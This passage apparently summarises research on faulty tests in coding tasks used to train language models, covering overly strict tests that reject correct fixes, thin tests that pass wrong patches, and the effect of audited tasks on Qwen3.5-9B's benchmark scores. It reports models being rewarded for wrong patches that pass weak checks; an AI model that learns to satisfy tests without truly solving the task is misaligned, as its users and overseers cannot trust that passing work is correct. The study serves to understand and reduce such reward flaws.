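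By this standard, 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) had a test that rejected correct fixes. The true share may be somewhat lower, because when two of the researchers checked 45 of the marked conditions, both agreed that 33 required something the issue and the code did not specify.

Adding the missing requirement to the issue report repaired some of the tasks. A model with 9 billion parameters then passed a repaired task an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts. In one task from the moto library, adding one sentence raised passes from zero to seven.

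The researchers then trained this model, Qwen3.5-9B, on either 512 original tasks or 512 audited ones of similar difficulty, with three runs for each set. It scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro after training on the audited tasks than after training on the original ones. Both benchmarks have label errors, but the researchers tested both versions of the model on the same tasks, none of which came from a project in the training data.

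Dropping the tasks that a model never solves, a common shortcut, brought no such gain, although most of those tasks were flawed. When every attempt at a task fails, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from it, flawed or not. Flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved did more harm. They supplied about a fifth of the groups of attempts from which it learned, and they rewarded patches for matching details that were not in the issue report.

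Thin tests were common too. Of 1,854 different passing patches, 26.1% were wrong. The researchers wrote 493 more tests, which caught about a quarter of the wrong patches, but training with the added tests did not detectably change the model's scores on new tasks. This result agrees with Zhang's MBPP experiment. The audit removed or repaired all the tasks it found with overly strict tests, while about three quarters of the wrong patches still earned a reward, so the result does not show that strict tests are worse than thin ones.

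A team that can check only some of its training tasks should start with those its model solves some of the time. Tasks the model never solves waste computing time, but their faulty tests have almost no effect on what it learns.
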